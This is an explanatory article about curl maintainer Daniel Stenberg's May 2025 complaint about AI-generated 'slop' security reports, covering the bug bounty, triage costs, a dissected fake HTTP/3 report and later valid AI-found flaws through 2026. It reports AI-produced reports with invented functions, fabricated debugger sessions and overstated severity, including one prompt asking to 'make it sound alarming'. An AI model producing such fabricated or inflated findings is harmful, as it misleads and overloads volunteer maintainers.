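# Daniel Stenberg's May 2025 statements on AI-generated security reports to curl

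## The May 2025 post, its background and its coverage

curl is an open-source command-line program that transfers data to and from servers by URL, over HTTP, HTTPS, FTP and many other protocols. Its transfer code also comes as a library, libcurl, for use inside other programs. Daniel Stenberg, a Swedish developer, founded the project and still leads it. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, he estimated in May 2026 that there are perhaps thirty billion installations of curl, then about thirty years old. He has worked on it full time since 2019.

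In early May 2025 Stenberg said on LinkedIn that he had had enough of "AI slop", his term for AI-generated reports that look competent but describe nonexistent security problems. People who reported flaws in curl would now have to say whether they had used AI, and the curl project would ban anyone who sent slop. He compared the effect of these reports to a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many sources send requests until a service can no longer serve its real users. He added that the project had not yet received one valid security report made with AI help.

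### How a security report reaches curl

Anyone can report a suspected flaw in curl. In May 2025 the usual way was a form on HackerOne, a commercial platform that companies and software projects use to receive security reports from outsiders. Stenberg described how the team handles a report in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). At first only the reporter and the curl security team, seven long-time maintainers in 2025, can see the report. Someone on the team replies within the first hour on average, and the team begins triage, which means checking whether the report describes a real problem and how serious it is. Triage takes from a few hours to several days and usually involves more than one member. Most reports describe no security problem, and the team closes them quickly. Some describe ordinary bugs, which go to the public bug tracker. A small fraction are valid, meaning the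 team confirms a real vulnerability.

For a valid report, the team and the reporter agree on a severity (low, medium, high or critical) and work out a first patch. The team adds a fix for a low or medium flaw to the public code early, without mentioning security, so that it gets some testing before the next release. It holds a fix for a high or critical flaw until about 48 hours before the release, which leaves attackers little time to study it. The team then writes an advisory that lists the affected versions and reserves a CVE (the public identifier for a confirmed vulnerability), which curl has the authority to issue itself. About a week before the release, it warns the people who package open-source operating systems. On release day, it publishes the CVE and makes the HackerOne conversation public. Of about eighty flaws that the team confirmed over five years or so, it rated only two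 above medium.

curl also paid for valid reports. The Stack, a technology news site, dates the project's HackerOne page to April 2019. According to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, this bug bounty paid 500 dollars for a flaw of low severity and up to 10,000 for a critical one. The money came from sponsors, and under curl's *BUG BOUNTY* rules a reporter became eligible only once the team had found the report credible and had published a patch and an advisory. An invented flaw could earn nothing unless it fooled the whole team, but it cost the sender very little to try.

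Stenberg was still defending curl's bug bounty in May 2025, the month of his complaint. A security tester on LinkedIn wanted to scrap crowd-sourced bounties and hire full-time staff. Stenberg replied in a comment, which The New Stack quoted in *Curl Fights a Flood of AI-Generated Bug Reports From HackerOne* (2025), that the bounty had so far paid 86,000 dollars for 78 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about 1,100 dollars each. He said that no professional would come close to that ratio of cost to results, and that curl had only ever managed to fund one full-time employee. He announced the bounty's end on daniel.haxx.se in January 2026.

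### Complaints before May 2025

Stenberg had been complaining about AI reports for well over a year. In January 2024 he published a blog post, *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. By then curl had received 415 reports under the bounty. The team had confirmed 64 as vulnerabilities and classed 77 as ordinary bugs or similar, so about two thirds were neither. Stenberg wrote that rubbish had never been much of a problem as long as it was easy to recognise. He was worried about rubbish that looked good, because it took longer to refute, and security work pushes other work aside.

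He gave two examples. In the first, a user claimed that the code changes for a serious, still unpublished flaw had leaked online, and mentioned having used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The report mixed up details of older issues, and the team closed it with little effort. The second arrived on 28 December 2023 and described a buffer overflow, a write past the end of a block of memory, in curl's code for WebSocket connections. It was written in proper English, included a proposed fix, and came from a user with a decent reputation on HackerOne. Nineteen minutes later, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the overflow. He asked where it was, received a series of hallucinations (false content that a language model presents as fact), and closed the report that afternoon. He could not be sure that a model had written the replies. The report was not eligible for a bounty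 because curl's WebSocket support was still experimental and the programme did not cover it.

Stenberg did not object to reporters using AI to translate or polish their English. He was convinced that AI tools would emerge that could find real flaws at least some of the time, but he also expected junk reports to increase.

Eleven months later, on 3 December 2024, Seth Larson announced a post making the same complaint, *Slop security reports for open source* (2024). Larson was security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation and did triage for several open-source projects, according to IT Brew's *Devs warn AI-generated, inaccurate bug reports are slamming open-source projects* (2025). ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* quoted him as saying that the reports he had been seeing looked potentially legitimate at first glance "and thus require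 time to refute". He used "slop" more broadly than Stenberg did, to cover spurious results from scanning tools and reports from people who had not thought, as well as the output of language models.

Larson feared that the work would burn maintainers out and wanted them to treat such reports as malicious even when the sender only meant to save effort. heise online's *To the point of burnout* lists his remedies: CAPTCHA puzzles, limits on how many reports a person can send, and publishing the names of those who send slop. His warning makes it unlikely that the problem Stenberg described came from something peculiar to curl or its bounty.

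### The post of 4 May

Stenberg published his LinkedIn post on Sunday 4 May 2025 at 15:43 UTC, according to the creation time encoded in the post's address. Most of the coverage is from two or three days later. In *Daniel's week* of 9 May, his weekly email to subscribers, he linked to the post and wrote that the sixth slop report of the year had arrived "this weekend" and that he had then gone to Mastodon and LinkedIn. He spent that weekend, 3 and 4 May, in Prague with some fifteen other curl developers at their annual meeting, which he describes in his blog post *curl up 2025 is over*. The report that prompted the post concerned HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's transfer protocol, and named a function that does not exist in curl.

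The programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied the text to his weblog on 6 May. It begins with a short outburst ("I'm putting my foot down on this craziness"), followed by two numbered points. The first is the disclosure question, which everyone reporting a flaw in curl on HackerOne now had to answer: "Did you use an AI to find the problem or generate this submission?" Reporters who said yes could still submit, but Stenberg warned them to expect a stream of follow-up questions to establish that some actual intelligence was involved.

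The second point is the ban: "We now ban every reporter INSTANTLY who submits reports we deem AI slop." On this wording, the ban applies to reports the curl team judges to be slop, and neither using AI nor concealing its use is enough to trigger it. Stenberg then wrote that "a threshold has been reached" and that curl was "effectively being DDoSed", a comparison, since the load fell on the people doing triage and not on a server. He added that curl would charge these reporters for the wasted time if it could, but gave no plan for doing so.

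The last sentence is separate from the numbered points: "We still have not seen a single valid security report done with AI help." It describes only the reports curl had received up to that Sunday. Stenberg was not predicting that valid AI-assisted reports would never come, and in January 2024 he had predicted that they would.

### The rest of the month

Stenberg also posted a screenshot of the new HackerOne question on Mastodon. By 9 May he was in contact with HackerOne, which told him it was working on improvements. On 12 May he wrote to curl's developer mailing list that it was about time the project had a written policy on AI, and asked for comments on a draft (*AI guidelines*, 2025). Several contributors reworked the draft over the next few days. He merged the result on 15 May and announced it the same day.

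The guidelines cover code contributions and translation as well as security reports. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of 16 May 2025 that they "don't outright ban AI use because I don't think we can", and that a ban would not benefit curl anyway. He reported in the same email that curl had received four security reports that week. None was valid, though two led to fixes for ordinary bugs. One was slop, and he had banned its sender immediately.

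HackerOne responded publicly on 16 May. Its co-founder Alex Rice said the company's code of conduct allows people to use AI to help write reports, but that HackerOne would treat hallucinated vulnerabilities as spam and penalize the sender. He told The New Stack that HackerOne had seen no widespread evidence of hallucinated reports and that report quality was rising overall. Rice was describing the whole platform and Stenberg a single project, so both could be right.

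Stenberg recorded a podcast interview about slop in the middle of the month, and an episode of the Open Source Security podcast featuring him came out at the start of the week of 26 May. That Thursday he met people from GitHub, the site that hosts curl's code, to discuss a feature that lets users write bug reports with GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot. He wrote in *Daniel's week* of 30 May 2025 that he had told them projects should have to opt in, because he suspected the feature would make it too easy to bury a project in long reports based on very little input.

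### How far the post spread, and how accurately

The post had 512,000 impressions on LinkedIn within five days. An impression is one display of a post on a screen, so fewer people than that read it. By 20 May it had more than 250 comments and 600 reposts, according to The New Stack. Stenberg thought it was possibly one of his most widely shared social media posts. He listed Hacker News, Ars Technica, The Register and the YouTube channel Low Level among the places that picked it up.

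Many outlets reprinted all or nearly all of the post, which kept their errors small. Most of the errors concerned who would be banned. On 7 May Thom Holwerda of the technology site OSNews ran the headline *curl bans "AI" security reports*, joined to an unrelated item about Mark Zuckerberg and AI friends. The headline overstated what Stenberg had announced. The full text, which OSNews printed directly below, includes the disclosure question, and asking reporters whether they had used AI would make little sense if curl refused all such reports. Holwerda followed the text with a polemic against AI in general. The same day someone went further on the Italian mailing list Nexa (2025), writing that curl's developers would ban people who report bugs found by AI, although Stenberg's rule would have welcomed a real bug found that way.

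The podcast's web page, Open Source Security's *Curl vs AI*, has a subtler mistake. It describes the ban as applying to people who pass off an AI report as human work or don't disclose their use of AI. This merges the two numbered points, as though the ban were the penalty for answering the question falsely. The page is otherwise carefully written, distinguishing Stenberg's first reaction from the guidelines that followed and including his suspicion that AI might one day be useful for security research.

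Sourav Rudra's *Curl is Done With AI Slop* (2025), published by the Linux news site It's FOSS on 6 May, reported the ban accurately in its headline and text but did not mention the disclosure question in its own words. Rudra looked up an earlier slop report, from December 2024, and concluded that the ban was justified. He then compared it to Gentoo Linux's decision to refuse AI-generated code. The comparison is poor because Gentoo's rule concerns the origin of the code, while curl's concerns the quality of the report. The German site heise online covered both numbered points and the report behind them in *cURL maintainer*. However, it introduced Stenberg as having a well-known aversion to AI-supported error reports, which is hard to reconcile with what he had written in January 2024.

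The New Stack published the longest of these articles, on 20 May, and was the one outlet that sought HackerOne's side. Much of the rest of the article consisted of LinkedIn replies to Stenberg. Hasnain Lakhani, a software engineer quoted in it, was surprised to find a comment he had posted at midnight in a news story, and wished the site had used the more interesting parts of it. The headline used the word "flood", but Stenberg had been more measured in a LinkedIn comment quoted further down, writing that the reports were "still not drowning us", though "the trend is not looking good".

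## In what sense curl was being DDoSed

A denial-of-service attack overloads a service with requests, and attackers often choose requests that take much less work to send than to answer. When the requests come from many sources, blocking one source does little. In Stenberg's comparison, the reports are the requests and the security team's attention is the server. He repeated the comparison that August without the word "effectively". According to its abstract, his talk *AI slop attacks on the curl project* (Stenberg, 2025) would show how slop "creates a DDoS on projects".

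The DDoS comparison depends on three premises. A false report takes almost no effort to make, a person has to check every report, and security reports take priority over other work. If all three are true, a few false reports can take up all of a small team's time.

### Cheap to send, costly to check

Reports are cheap to produce. In slides from October 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost 315 dollars in fees and produced 3,560 findings, at about nine cents each. An engineer spending half an hour on each finding would need 1,780 hours to review them all. The company put the cost of that labour at 128,000 dollars, some 400 times the price of the scan. This is one example from a vendor, and the slides do not give the share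 of findings that were correct, but review would still cost far more than the scan even if the figures were well off.

Whether a person must check every report is less clear. Under curl's disclosure policy, someone on the team confirms that a human has seen the report, and the team then investigates its claims and explains any rejection. The project set these rules itself and could in principle let a machine screen reports first. Jim Clover, who runs an IT company, proposed this on LinkedIn after asking ChatGPT about the report that had provoked Stenberg. According to The New Stack, ChatGPT correctly described the report as technically unsound and pointed out that it cited functions that don't exist. Larson had already rejected the idea in March 2025 because it would mean using even more generative AI. That objection doesn't address whether a filter would work. One correct answer doesn't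 settle that either, since nobody knows how many real vulnerabilities such a filter would have thrown out, and missing one is far worse for curl than reading a bad report.

There is good evidence from 2026 that security reports displace other work. In May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that he was spending almost all his days on them. In June he apologised to curl's mailing list for having merged so few of the changes waiting for review (*Daniel's week*, 5 June 2026). The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg writes in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the maintainers went back to reviewing features, to neglected parts of the code and to gaps in the documentation. Most of the reports in 2026 were accurate, but a false report gets the same priority until someone refutes it.

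### Report 3125832

The report that provoked the LinkedIn post, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025), was number 3125832 on HackerOne, dated 4 May 2025 and marked as high severity. It claimed that a malicious server could corrupt the memory of curl 8.13.0, crash it and perhaps run code on the user's machine. HTTP/3 carries several requests over one connection, each in its own stream. The server would supposedly declare that stream 3 depended on stream 7 and stream 7 on stream 3. A program that followed this loop without checking for it might call the same function repeatedly until it crashed, so the idea would sound reasonable to many programmers.

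evilginx provided what looked like thorough evidence. It began with a patch for aioquic, a real Python library for HTTP/3, that would turn it into the malicious server. The patch does not stand up to a close reading. Its header announces nine new lines and five follow, and the identifiers for the old and new versions of the file, 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a, look like placeholders. In the server script, a comment promises a hundred streams above a loop that opens fifty.

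evilginx then gave instructions for gdb, a tool for stopping a program and inspecting its memory. They told the reader to pause curl in a function named `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`, and evilginx included the output of the crash that was supposed to follow inside that function. In that output, one of the processor's registers contained `0x4141414141414141`, which is the letter A eight times. The server script sends long runs of As, so a real overflow could well have left that value there.

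The function doesn't exist. "There is no function named like this", Stenberg replied to evilginx. The name is plausible because curl can use the libraries ngtcp2 and nghttp3 for HTTP/3, as curl's advisory for a real flaw, *CVE-2026-9545* (2026), mentions. In his October 2026 slides, Stenberg dissects what appears to be the same report and lists the debugger session, the crash and the register contents as inventions too.

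HTTP/3 also has no stream dependencies that could form a loop. They belong to HTTP/2's original priority scheme, in which a client could arrange its requests in a tree to tell the server what to send first. Oku and Pardue's *Extensible Prioritization Scheme for HTTP* (RFC 9218) describes that scheme as complex and little deployed, and a later revision of HTTP/2 deprecated it. The base standard for HTTP/3, RFC 9114, defines no prioritization, according to the *Prioritization* chapter of *HTTP/3 explained*, a guide on Stenberg's site. Under RFC 9218, a client can give each response an urgency from 0 to 7 and say whether it can use the response piece by piece, but neither setting refers to another stream.

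evilginx had the direction wrong as well. The attack depends on the server sending a message called PRIORITY_UPDATE, which only clients may send. A client that receives one must treat it as a connection error. So anyone who knew the standard could reject the report without running anything, but few people do know it.

A year later, on 20 May 2026, Joshua Rogers of Aisle Research reported a real flaw in how curl handled stream dependencies in HTTP/2. libcurl could use memory it had already released, but only if an application set up a dependency tree with a very rarely used option, reset the transfer and then closed it. curl's advisory, *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026), rates the severity as low and lists 8.13.0, the version evilginx had named, among those affected. The two reports have nothing else in common, since Rogers's flaw depended on what the application did, regardless of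 what the server sent. Still, a maintainer who had learned to close every report about stream dependencies on sight would have closed a valid one.

### Why it takes an expert to refute

Harry Sintonen, a security researcher, explained on Mastodon in May 2025 why reports like this one convince non-specialists, at least at a glance. The steps for reproducing the problem are too vague to follow, or depend on patches to imaginary code. A failed attempt proves little, because the sender can blame the set-up. When a maintainer objects that a function doesn't exist, the sender refers to an older or newer version and cites code changes that don't exist either. An expert can find the discrepancies, but it takes time, and most organisations have few experts who can do it.

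Sintonen concluded that some organisations pay bounties without properly analysing the reports, because paying costs less. His evidence was evilginx's public record on HackerOne, where Randy Clinton, a software engineer, counted more than 1,900 dollars in earlier bounties from companies including Adobe and Starbucks. The reports that earned those bounties may have been valid, so the payments don't prove Sintonen's conclusion.

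Stenberg thought evilginx had misjudged curl, whose maintainers know their code far better than the average organisation and "can smell #aislop miles away". The dates support him, since the report is dated 4 May and was public by that afternoon. Gooding (2025), in *AI Slop Is Polluting Bug Bounty Platforms with Fake Vulnerability Reports*, adds that evilginx closed the report as not applicable, which doesn't harm a sender's reputation on HackerOne when the sender does it. Evilginx lost nothing by the attempt, and it probably took less of the maintainers' time than the WebSocket report of December 2023, which Stenberg spent part of a day on.

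In January 2024, Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that "Better crap is worse", summing up his worry about convincing but worthless reports. He also compared the senders to email spammers, who leave the burden to the receiver. By that measure, report 3125832 was fairly mild. Stenberg lost patience with it because it was the sixth of its kind in 2025.

### The cost in hours

In *Death by a thousand slops*, published in July, Stenberg (2025) gave figures that allow a rough estimate of the time reports took. Each report engaged three or four people, each for perhaps half an hour and sometimes as long as three hours, which comes to between 1.5 and 12 person-hours. curl was receiving about two reports a week in 2025, and about a fifth were AI slop, so one slop report arrived every two and a half weeks. Eight reports came in during the week before he wrote, but he did not specify how many were slop.

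| | Reports | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average week in 2025, slop only | 0.4 | 0.6 to 4.8 |
| Average week in 2025, all reports | 2 | 3 to 24 |
| The week with eight reports | 8 | 12 to 96 |

The upper figures are surely too high for most weeks, since the team dismisses most reports quickly. The amount in the first row is small enough that a company with a paid security department would hardly notice it.

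curl has no such department. Stenberg works on curl full time and wrote that he could lose three hours and still have time for other things. His colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl, which makes 18 hours for the six of them. If Stenberg is one of the people on every report, the other two or three spend between 0.4 and 3.6 hours on slop in an average week. In the week with eight reports they would have spent between 8 and 72 hours on all of them. The lower figure is nearly half of what they had, and the higher one is four times as much. So the comparison with a DDoS attack is weak for an average week and fairly good for a bad one. By September 2025 the rate had risen to three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg, so busy weeks were becoming normal.

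The team was also finding fewer vulnerabilities per hour of triage. By January 2024 it had confirmed 64 of 415 reports, or 15 percent. By early July 2025, about 5 percent of that year's reports had proved valid. At 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, the triage time per real vulnerability had risen from 10–78 person-hours to 30–240. In a talk that LWN covered, Stenberg similarly estimated that the share of reports that were real had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30.

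Most of that fall must have come from reports that the team did not count as AI slop. If a hundred reports from 2025 include twenty that are slop and five that are valid, removing the slop leaves five valid reports out of eighty. That is about 6 percent, still far below 15. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many people who sent the other reports, without leaving obvious traces. In January 2026, when he announced that the bounty would end, he wrote that researchers might already have found the easy flaws in the bounty's first five years. Both explanations could be true, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

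### Objections to the comparison

Strictly speaking, nobody was denied service. Curl received only six slop reports in four months, and Stenberg wrote that May that they were not drowning the team. In September 2025 the team still answered new reports within an hour on average. Valid reports also got through, and the number of vulnerabilities confirmed under the bounty rose from 78 in May to 81 in July. In networking terms, this was degraded service at worst. Stenberg's comparison fits how the reports used up the team's time better than it fits the result.

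No attacker was coordinating the reports either. Stenberg thought many of the senders sincerely believed they were helping and had fallen for the marketing of AI products. The comparison to a DDoS still largely holds, because a server can also collapse when a popular site links to it and thousands of well-meaning readers arrive at once. The word "distributed" is even more apt without a coordinator. Stenberg complained that for every sender who went away there were a thousand more.

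The reports did have a common cause, though, which he suspected was the bounty. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programmes that paid for reports, such as those of Ruby, Node and Rails. Over the four quarters before January 2026, reports to curl rose sharply, while reports to the others stayed mostly flat or declined slightly. Since those programmes paid too, money alone can't explain the difference, and Stenberg left the question open. Other projects were also affected. Benjamin Piouffle of Open Collective, quoted by Gooding, described an inbox "flooded with AI garbage", which his technically skilled reviewers could still filter.

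The strongest objection to the May post is that many of the bad reports were written by people, or at least looked that way. Stenberg conceded in July that curl was also getting more "human slop", and that it had the same effect. If so, the overload came from bad reports in general, and AI slop was the part the team could recognise.

### 2026 as a test

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that, as of October 2026, slop reports had practically disappeared since the spring and new reports were typically accurate, though far too long. If false reports had been the main cause of the team's overload, 2026 should have been an easier year.

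In April 2026, reports were coming in at about twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*. On Thursday 14 May, a public holiday in Sweden, 18 arrived within 24 hours, as many as curl would have received in two months two years earlier (*Daniel's week* of 18 May 2026). Later that month the average was more than one a day. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time, and that he was worried about his teammates. In October, about ten reports a day came in over a weekend and the days after it, and sorting them took most of his week (*Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026). Even at the lowest estimate from July 2025, ten reports take 15 person-hours.

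They probably take more work, because the team is finished with a false report once it has refuted it, but still has to fix and publish the flaw in a valid one. In his October slides, Stenberg says that assessment alone takes hours to days per issue, and longer for better reports. The 14 October release was to fix 22 vulnerabilities (Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Stenberg also argues that the team cannot ignore valid reports without betraying curl's users and the customers who pay for secure releases.

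curl came closest to an actual denial of service in July 2026, when it turned real reporters away. In *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) he announced that the HackerOne form would close from 1 July to 3 August, after about four months of "huge pressure". People with paid support contracts could still get help. Everyone else had to wait, whatever they had found. The team had chosen to close the form, and it did so under a load of mostly accurate reports, something it had never done during the worst of the slop.

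So a team can be overloaded without false reports, but the false ones in 2025 may still have done harm. The number of reports and the work per report both rose in 2026, so that year is a poor test for separating the two. Comparing two summers is more informative. Eight reports in one week of July 2025 led Stenberg to write about death by a thousand slops. Seven arrived in the first week after the 2026 pause, as Stenberg (2026) told his subscribers on 7 August. A week later he called the frequency "rather low" and said the team was happy (*Daniel's week* of 14 August 2026). The maintainers had just had a month's rest and had seen far worse that spring, so part of the difference reflects what they were used to. Another part is probably that their work now produced useful results, whereas a false report leaves them with nothing to show for their time.

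Next, the team tried to spread the work. Since 26 October 2026, it has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public on GitHub, where anyone can help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that all the key maintainers felt "strained, overloaded". He admitted that each report would take as much work as before, but hoped more people would share it. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026), he asked outsiders to comment on whether an issue was a vulnerability and how serious it was.

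On 5 November the team received a single email with 45 supposed vulnerabilities from OSS-Scanner, a service in which the AI company Anthropic scans open-source code. curl had asked to take part. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one proposed a fix that would have created the flaw it was meant to remove. So 41 of the 45 findings were real problems, but the 36 bugs had arrived labelled as vulnerabilities, and the team had to assess each of them as one. Stenberg filed the bugs over several days to lessen the impact, and eleven were still waiting for a fix on 18 November. He wrote that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

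## The claim that no valid report had come with AI help

Stenberg ended his May 2025 LinkedIn post with the sentence "We still have not seen a single valid security report done with AI help." The claim covered only reports to curl, and an AI-assisted report that led only to an ordinary bug fix didn't count as valid. The team also couldn't count AI help it didn't know about. The five vulnerabilities that curl confirmed eighteen months later, in November 2026, came from an AI service.

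"AI help" covers even asking a chatbot to tidy the English in a report after finding the flaw by hand. Stenberg had never minded that use, but if his claim is read literally, a single valid report of that kind would have made it false.

### The selection problem

Before the disclosure question, the team had no regular way of learning who had used AI. Some reporters said so, including one who mentioned Bard in 2023. Others revealed it through their style. Stenberg told Ars Technica that the reports were friendly and polite, in perfect English with neat bullet points (Purdy, 2025, *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting “AI slop” vulnerabilities*). One sender had left his prompt in the report, with the instruction to "make it sound alarming".

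Maintainers notice these signs mainly when the report is also wrong. A maintainer who reads a correct report in flawless English has no reason to ask whether AI helped write it. Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se in January 2024 that traces of AI in the wording were not an immediate red flag, since the report could still be true. The team would therefore tend to miss AI help in valid reports.

The curl team confirmed fourteen vulnerabilities under the bounty between January 2024 and May 2025. Chatbots were in wide use by then, and HackerOne's Alex Rice was telling journalists that AI made reports clearer, especially from people whose first language wasn't English. It would be surprising if none of the fourteen reporters had used a chatbot, so Stenberg's claim, read literally, was probably false when he wrote it, though nobody could have shown that. He more likely meant that AI had not found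 the flaw or done most of the work in any valid report, which is easier to believe. Even so, there may have been an occasional valid AI-based report earlier, according to *AI slop?*, an article published that autumn in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen.

The number of known AI reports was also small. Stenberg published a list of 21 slop reports in July 2025, and report 3125832 is the fifteenth. If the first fifteen on the list were the only AI reports curl had received by 4 May, and AI made no difference to a report's chance of being valid, there would be a 9 percent chance that all fifteen were invalid at the old rate of 15 percent valid. At the 2025 rate of 5 percent, the chance would be 46 percent. The count alone is weak evidence that AI reports were worse than others, and the invented functions and debugger sessions in them are much better evidence.

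Stenberg's complaints may also have kept good reports away. Joshua Rogers, who reported the HTTP/2 flaw of May 2026 for Aisle Research, was working in security at a cryptocurrency company in 2025 when he began finding bugs in curl with AI tools. He told Elektroniktidningen that he could see the bugs in the code but hesitated to report them because he feared he was wrong and would end up in the "hall of shame". The disclosure question did not solve the problem either. Stenberg said in the talk Brockmeier covered that most people soon stopped admitting they had used AI.

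### What Stenberg thought AI could do

A record of failures up to May 2025 differs from a claim that AI cannot find flaws. Stenberg came closest to the latter claim in his interview with Purdy, where he said that "LLMs cannot find security problems, at least not like they are being used here." The qualification matters because he was referring to people who gave a chatbot some of curl's code and passed on whatever came back.

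Stenberg had described the same habit in January 2024, when he predicted that working tools would come. He also suspected that, for a long time to come, "an ever so tiny (intelligent) human check" would make the results of any such tool much better. He had no good examples then, and still had none from curl in May 2025.

In 2024, Google's security team used Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, to discover a critical and previously unknown flaw in the database SQLite, according to Elektroniktidningen. This discovery did not contradict Stenberg's statement, which was only about curl, but it would have disproved a broader claim that AI could not find real vulnerabilities.

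### The bounties paid to evilginx

The main counter-evidence at the time was that other organisations had paid evilginx for earlier reports. The New Stack cited these payments as a sign that AI-generated reports might have helped other projects. That would follow only if the paid reports were both valid and AI-generated, and the payments don't establish either. Stenberg's claim was also only about curl, so payments from other organisations couldn't contradict it.

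Sintonen's explanation, that paying can be cheaper than checking, is plausible. Contrast Security reported labour costs for reviewing its AI scan that come to about 72 dollars an hour. At that rate, curl's 500-dollar bounty for a minor flaw would cover about seven hours of an engineer's time, and by Stenberg's estimate one assessment can take longer. A company without a suitable expert could well save money by paying a small bounty once, though this would encourage the sender to submit more reports.

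### August and September 2025

The claim stopped being true on 11 August 2025, fourteen weeks after the post, when Google's Big Sleep team reported a flaw in how curl handled cookies. A website can mark a cookie as secure, which should stop an unencrypted connection to the same site from replacing it. When curl compared the path of a secure cookie with that of a possible replacement, it could read past the end of a one-byte block of memory. OSV's *CURL CVE 2025 9086*, an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists the severity as low and the bounty as 505 dollars. Stenberg (2025) credits Google Big Sleep with the report in the advisory he published on 10 September, the day curl released the fix.

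In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg called the Big Sleep report the first curl had received that seemed to have used AI to identify a security problem accurately. He added that nobody at curl knew how much of the work was AI and how much was human, and that the exchange had "felt very human". Given that uncertainty, the report is weak evidence that AI can do the job alone, but it is enough to show that a valid report can come with AI help, which was the subject of the May sentence. The case also illustrates the selection problem. The curl team knew about the AI because the reporting team was named after it, and the same report from an unknown researcher might have passed as ordinary human work.

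Rogers's first report followed in mid-September. It accurately described a buffer overflow in curl's code for using Kerberos, a login system, with FTP. But that code was too broken for anyone to reach the overflow, so curl issued no CVE and removed the feature. On 23 September, Stanislav Fort of Aisle, which builds AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, sent a report that the team did confirm.

Rogers meanwhile gave Stenberg a list of over 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI code scanner named ZeroPath. Stenberg and his colleague Stefan Eissing went through it in a couple of days, and curl merged about 50 fixes. The rest included some false positives and many points too minor to bother with. Rogers then sent 47 more, then another 158, and Fort added two lists with about twenty in total. Rogers says in *Retrospective* that curl had by then fixed around 150 bugs detected by ZeroPath,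 and that Stenberg estimated about a fifth of the scanner's findings were false positives.

The lists have little bearing on the claim about valid reports, though they got far more publicity than Big Sleep's cookie flaw. Willison's *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports* found them especially notable in light of the angry May post. Stenberg, however, described the first list as mostly smaller bugs, with perhaps one or two actual security flaws. Under the definition curl used for its statistics, Big Sleep's single report counted for more than 49 of Rogers's 50 fixes would have if none of those 49 concerned security.

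### What the tools and their users did differently

Rogers had spent several months testing commercial scanners, and wrote that no vendor had paid him to review them. He did not know exactly how they worked internally, but pieced together a general account from their output and a description ZeroPath had published. In *Hacking with AI SASTs*, Rogers explains that a scanner first indexes the whole codebase and maps its structure. Some also try to work out what the program is for, because behaviour that would be a flaw in one program may be the purpose of another.

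Next the scanner needs places to start, since asking a model to find any vulnerability in a few hundred thousand lines of code does not work. It may run conventional analysis tools with very loose settings, which produce many false alarms, or ask the model about one function or file at a time. From each suspicious spot, it follows the variables and function calls through the rest of the code. Finally, it tries to discard duplicates, problems that other code already guards against, and findings the model made up. Someone who pastes a fragment of curl into a chatbot skips nearly all of these steps. A search of the source code would have shown that the function evilginx named did not exist.

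The last stage was far from perfect. Rogers found that ZeroPath often reported the same problem twice and misread macros, the shorthand that C programmers define for stretches of code. But it also found problems that curl's older tools had missed. Those tools need a working build, and curl can be built in a great many ways for different systems and libraries. The AI scanners read the source without building it, so they reached code that hardly any tool had examined. They could also compare the code with its comments and with the rules of a protocol. In TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol, a client should keep using the server address and port from which it first received a reply. ZeroPath reported that curl accepted packets from any address, which would let an attacker on the network take over the transfer.

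Rogers, with fifteen years in security, also differed from the typical sender of slop. He ran the tools on the code from several angles and checked the results by hand and with other AI models before reporting anything. Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen that a good tool became powerful when someone competent used it. That fits his prediction about the human check, but the large list fits it less well. After Rogers's first reports, Stenberg had asked for the unreviewed results so he could sort them himself. About a quarter led to fixes, and few were plainly false. So the tools produced useful material before anyone had filtered it, though it took two of curl's best-informed maintainers to turn it into fixes.

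Slop kept arriving throughout. In 2025, fewer than one report in twenty was valid, even counting those from Big Sleep and Fort. A few skilled users with specialised tools had made Stenberg's claim out of date, but the average report had not changed.

### The record in 2026

In April 2026 Stenberg wrote that slop was "not a problem anymore". He dated the change to March, when curl returned to HackerOne after a month of taking reports on GitHub. On Mastodon, where he posts as bagder, he attributed it to better tools. The team was confirming 15 to 16 percent of reports as vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024, and almost every report showed signs of AI. This largely removes the selection problem, because when nearly all reporters use AI, the valid reports must include many made with its help, whether or not anyone admits it.

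Most reports still did not describe vulnerabilities. In *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026, Stenberg told subscribers that the team had confirmed one of seven reports that arrived in one week that April, and that others were ordinary bugs or cases of unclear documentation. In November, he put the share of ordinary bugs earlier in the year at about 43 percent. Together with the April figure for vulnerabilities, that means nearly three in five reports pointed to something real, compared with one in three in January 2024, though the sum is rough because the periods don't match exactly. In his October 2026 slides, which charted the rates up to September, Stenberg wrote that the slop rate "stays low" and that the reports were "Accurate often enough", but that they were often wrong about security.

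In April, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was so good at finding security flaws that only selected companies would get it at first. Stenberg accepted an offer of access but never received it, and someone else ran the scan for him. The report of 6 May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that after several hours' work the curl team agreed with one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty other bugs, with very few false positives.

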